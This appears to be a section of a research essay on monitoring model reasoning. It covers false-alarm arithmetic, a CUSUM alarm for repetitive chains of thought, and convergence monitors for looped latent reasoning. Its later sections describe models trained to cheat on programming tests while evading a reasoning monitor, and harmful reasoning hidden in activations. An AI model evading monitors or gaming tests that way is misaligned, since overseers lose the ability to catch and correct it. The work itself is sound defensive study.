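As an invented example, suppose a model completes 10,000 runs and gets 5% of the answers wrong. The alarm goes off for 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Right answer | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

Only 39% of the alarms point to a wrong answer. The 200 missed errors leave an error rate of 2.2% among answers that raised no alarm, compared with 5% among all answers. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the reviews take about 65 hours, or 13 minutes for each error found.

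Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers more than catching more errors. If the alarm went off for only 1% of right answers, it would produce 95 false alarms, and 76% of all alarms would be correct. If it caught 90% of the errors but still went off for 5% of right answers, 49% would be correct. The problem gets worse when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the original alarm would produce 60 true alarms and 495 false ones.

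False alarms are less of a problem if the response is automatic. Doubling the number of passes for the 775 flagged runs adds about 8% to the total computation. Extra passes can also do harm, but if they correct half of the 300 flagged errors and spoil 5% of the 475 flagged right answers, the number of errors falls from 500 to 374.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The alarm classifies 93.25% of the runs correctly, but an alarm that never went off would classify 95% correctly. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, avoids this problem by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. The alarm in the illustration scores 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and one that never goes off scores zero. But this score doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can't be used to predict the reviewers' workload.

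### An alarm for repetitive writing

Researchers appear to have tested only one sequential alarm on a similar problem, and it monitors written reasoning. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that get stuck repeating themselves. They collected 700 problems that tend to cause this, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. One model repeated the same sentences on 45% of them. The hidden states often began to revisit the same regions before the wording repeated, so Duan and colleagues tried to raise an alarm during that interval.

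They first trained a linear classifier to distinguish hidden states in repetitive text from those in normal text. For each new sentence, the classifier takes the average state at the model's last layer and produces a score x(i), which is higher when the state looks more like repetition. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, then adds up the scores:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r),

where r is the average score in normal reasoning. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

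For example, suppose r is −1 and the alarm goes off when S stays above 4 for three sentences in a row. A single sentence with a score of 2 raises S from 0 to 3, and if the following sentences score −2, S falls back to 0 in three steps. If every sentence scores 0.5, S rises by 1.5 each time, passes 4 at the third sentence and sets off the alarm at the fifth. CUSUM can therefore detect a small but lasting change without raising an alarm for a brief spike.

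Duan and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 50 runs per model that had not become repetitive. They then tested it on eight models, using equal numbers of repetitive and normal runs.

| Version | Repetitive runs caught early | False alarms on normal runs | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sentences in a row | 64–76% | 24–34% | 37–51 sentences |
| One sentence is enough | 72–86% | 40–62% | 42–55 sentences |

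The false-alarm rate is surprisingly high. Duan and colleagues describe the threshold as one to two times the highest value of S in the 50 calibration runs. If those runs were typical, a new normal run should exceed their maximum only about 2% of the time (1 in 51). Either the calibration runs were not typical or the actual procedure differed from this description.

In practice, most runs would not be repetitive, so a larger share of alarms would be false. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the alarm caught 76% of repetitive runs and went off in 28% of normal ones. If 5% of 10,000 runs became repetitive, there would be 380 true alarms and 2,660 false ones. Predicting repetition is also much harder than recognising it. The classifier distinguished repetitive text from normal text with more than 99% accuracy in the two models where Duan and colleagues measured this.

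The results don't transfer directly to latent loops. A written chain of thought provides hundreds of sentences, whereas one Huginn run provides 32 states per token. Duan and colleagues could also see in the text when repetition began, which gave them labels for training and testing, but a latent loop has no such visible sign of failure.

As a model became stuck in written reasoning, the cosine similarity between its states in successive repetitions approached 1, so high similarity was a sign of failure. In a looped model, it may instead mean that the loop has finished.

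Adding up small deviations, as CUSUM does, could still help detect slow drift. A state that changes by 1.9% at every pass never breaks the 2% rule of Huang, Shi and colleagues. If finished loops normally change by 0.5% per pass, CUSUM would add 1.4 points each time and exceed a threshold of 10 after eight passes. These numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold would need testing on real loops.

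### What the signal could and could not reveal

Convergence measurements could show that a computation is unfinished or unstable. If the state is still changing a lot, or the answer depends on the random start, there is reason to hesitate before acting on the output, though neither sign proves an error.

A wrong answer that every run settles on would not trigger an alarm, and many of the 200 missed errors in the illustration would probably be of this kind.

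The monitor could not reveal a harmful aim either. A model reasoning about how to sabotage a task might settle just as quickly, and give equally consistent results across restarts, as one reasoning about how to do it properly. A written sentence such as "Let's hack" can reveal the aim, but the residual contains no information about what the state represents, so a convergence monitor can't do the main job of a chain-of-thought monitor. A low residual could also create a false sense of safety. Korbak and colleagues warn of this risk even when monitoring written reasoning, which can look harmless while a model does its harmful reasoning in its activations.

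Developers may want to use monitoring in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that this requires models to keep readable chains of thought, possibly with the help of another model that translates their reasoning into text. If such a translator existed for latent states, convergence measurements could help determine which state to translate. On the starfish question, for example, an early state of Huginn would have decoded to "fish" and a later one to "echinoderm". Translating the early states would still be useful for learning which options the model had considered.

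The measurements could also help estimate how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. If one of Huginn's states settles after ten passes, the remaining 22 passes, or 88 layers, mostly repeat the same computation. Pachocki's argument about Astra rests on its depth, and a looped model's layer count could overstate how much serial reasoning it does. A safety argument would have to consider the tokens that take longest to settle, because a harmful plan might need only a few of them.

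### Training models to look converged

A measurement becomes less informative when training rewards it. If developers reward small residuals or agreement between runs, a model may learn to produce them whether or not its reasoning is complete. Even without such a reward, training can change how closely convergence tracks correctness, as the experiments with Equilibrium Reasoners showed.

Researchers have measured a similar effect in written reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Afterwards, the monitor caught only 1.4% of the programs that cheated on the tests. Pressure unrelated to a monitor can also make reasoning less informative. When Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to reason more briefly, its average monitorability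 on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4.

They then tried to repair the damage with more training. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict, and it penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. The penalty discourages the model from inventing a private code. Because the training uses no feedback from a monitor, the model doesn't learn from it which monitor to evade.

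In the programming experiment, this raised the share of cheating programs that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms reached 20.1%. These results suggest that developers could also train latent states to be more informative, although Anwar and colleagues worked only with written reasoning.

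Keeping a measurement out of the training reward may not be enough to protect it. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training environments, they may gradually select for models that the monitor doesn't catch. Choosing the version of a looped model with the fewest convergence alarms could have the same effect.

An overseer should also set the threshold again after each round of training. The role of the latent states can change while accuracy rises, as in the Coconut models that Jin and colleagues followed, so an old threshold may stop working without any drop in accuracy. To check for this, the developer could reserve a set of questions with known answers, never use them for training or for choosing between versions, and regularly test whether alarms on them still coincide with errors.
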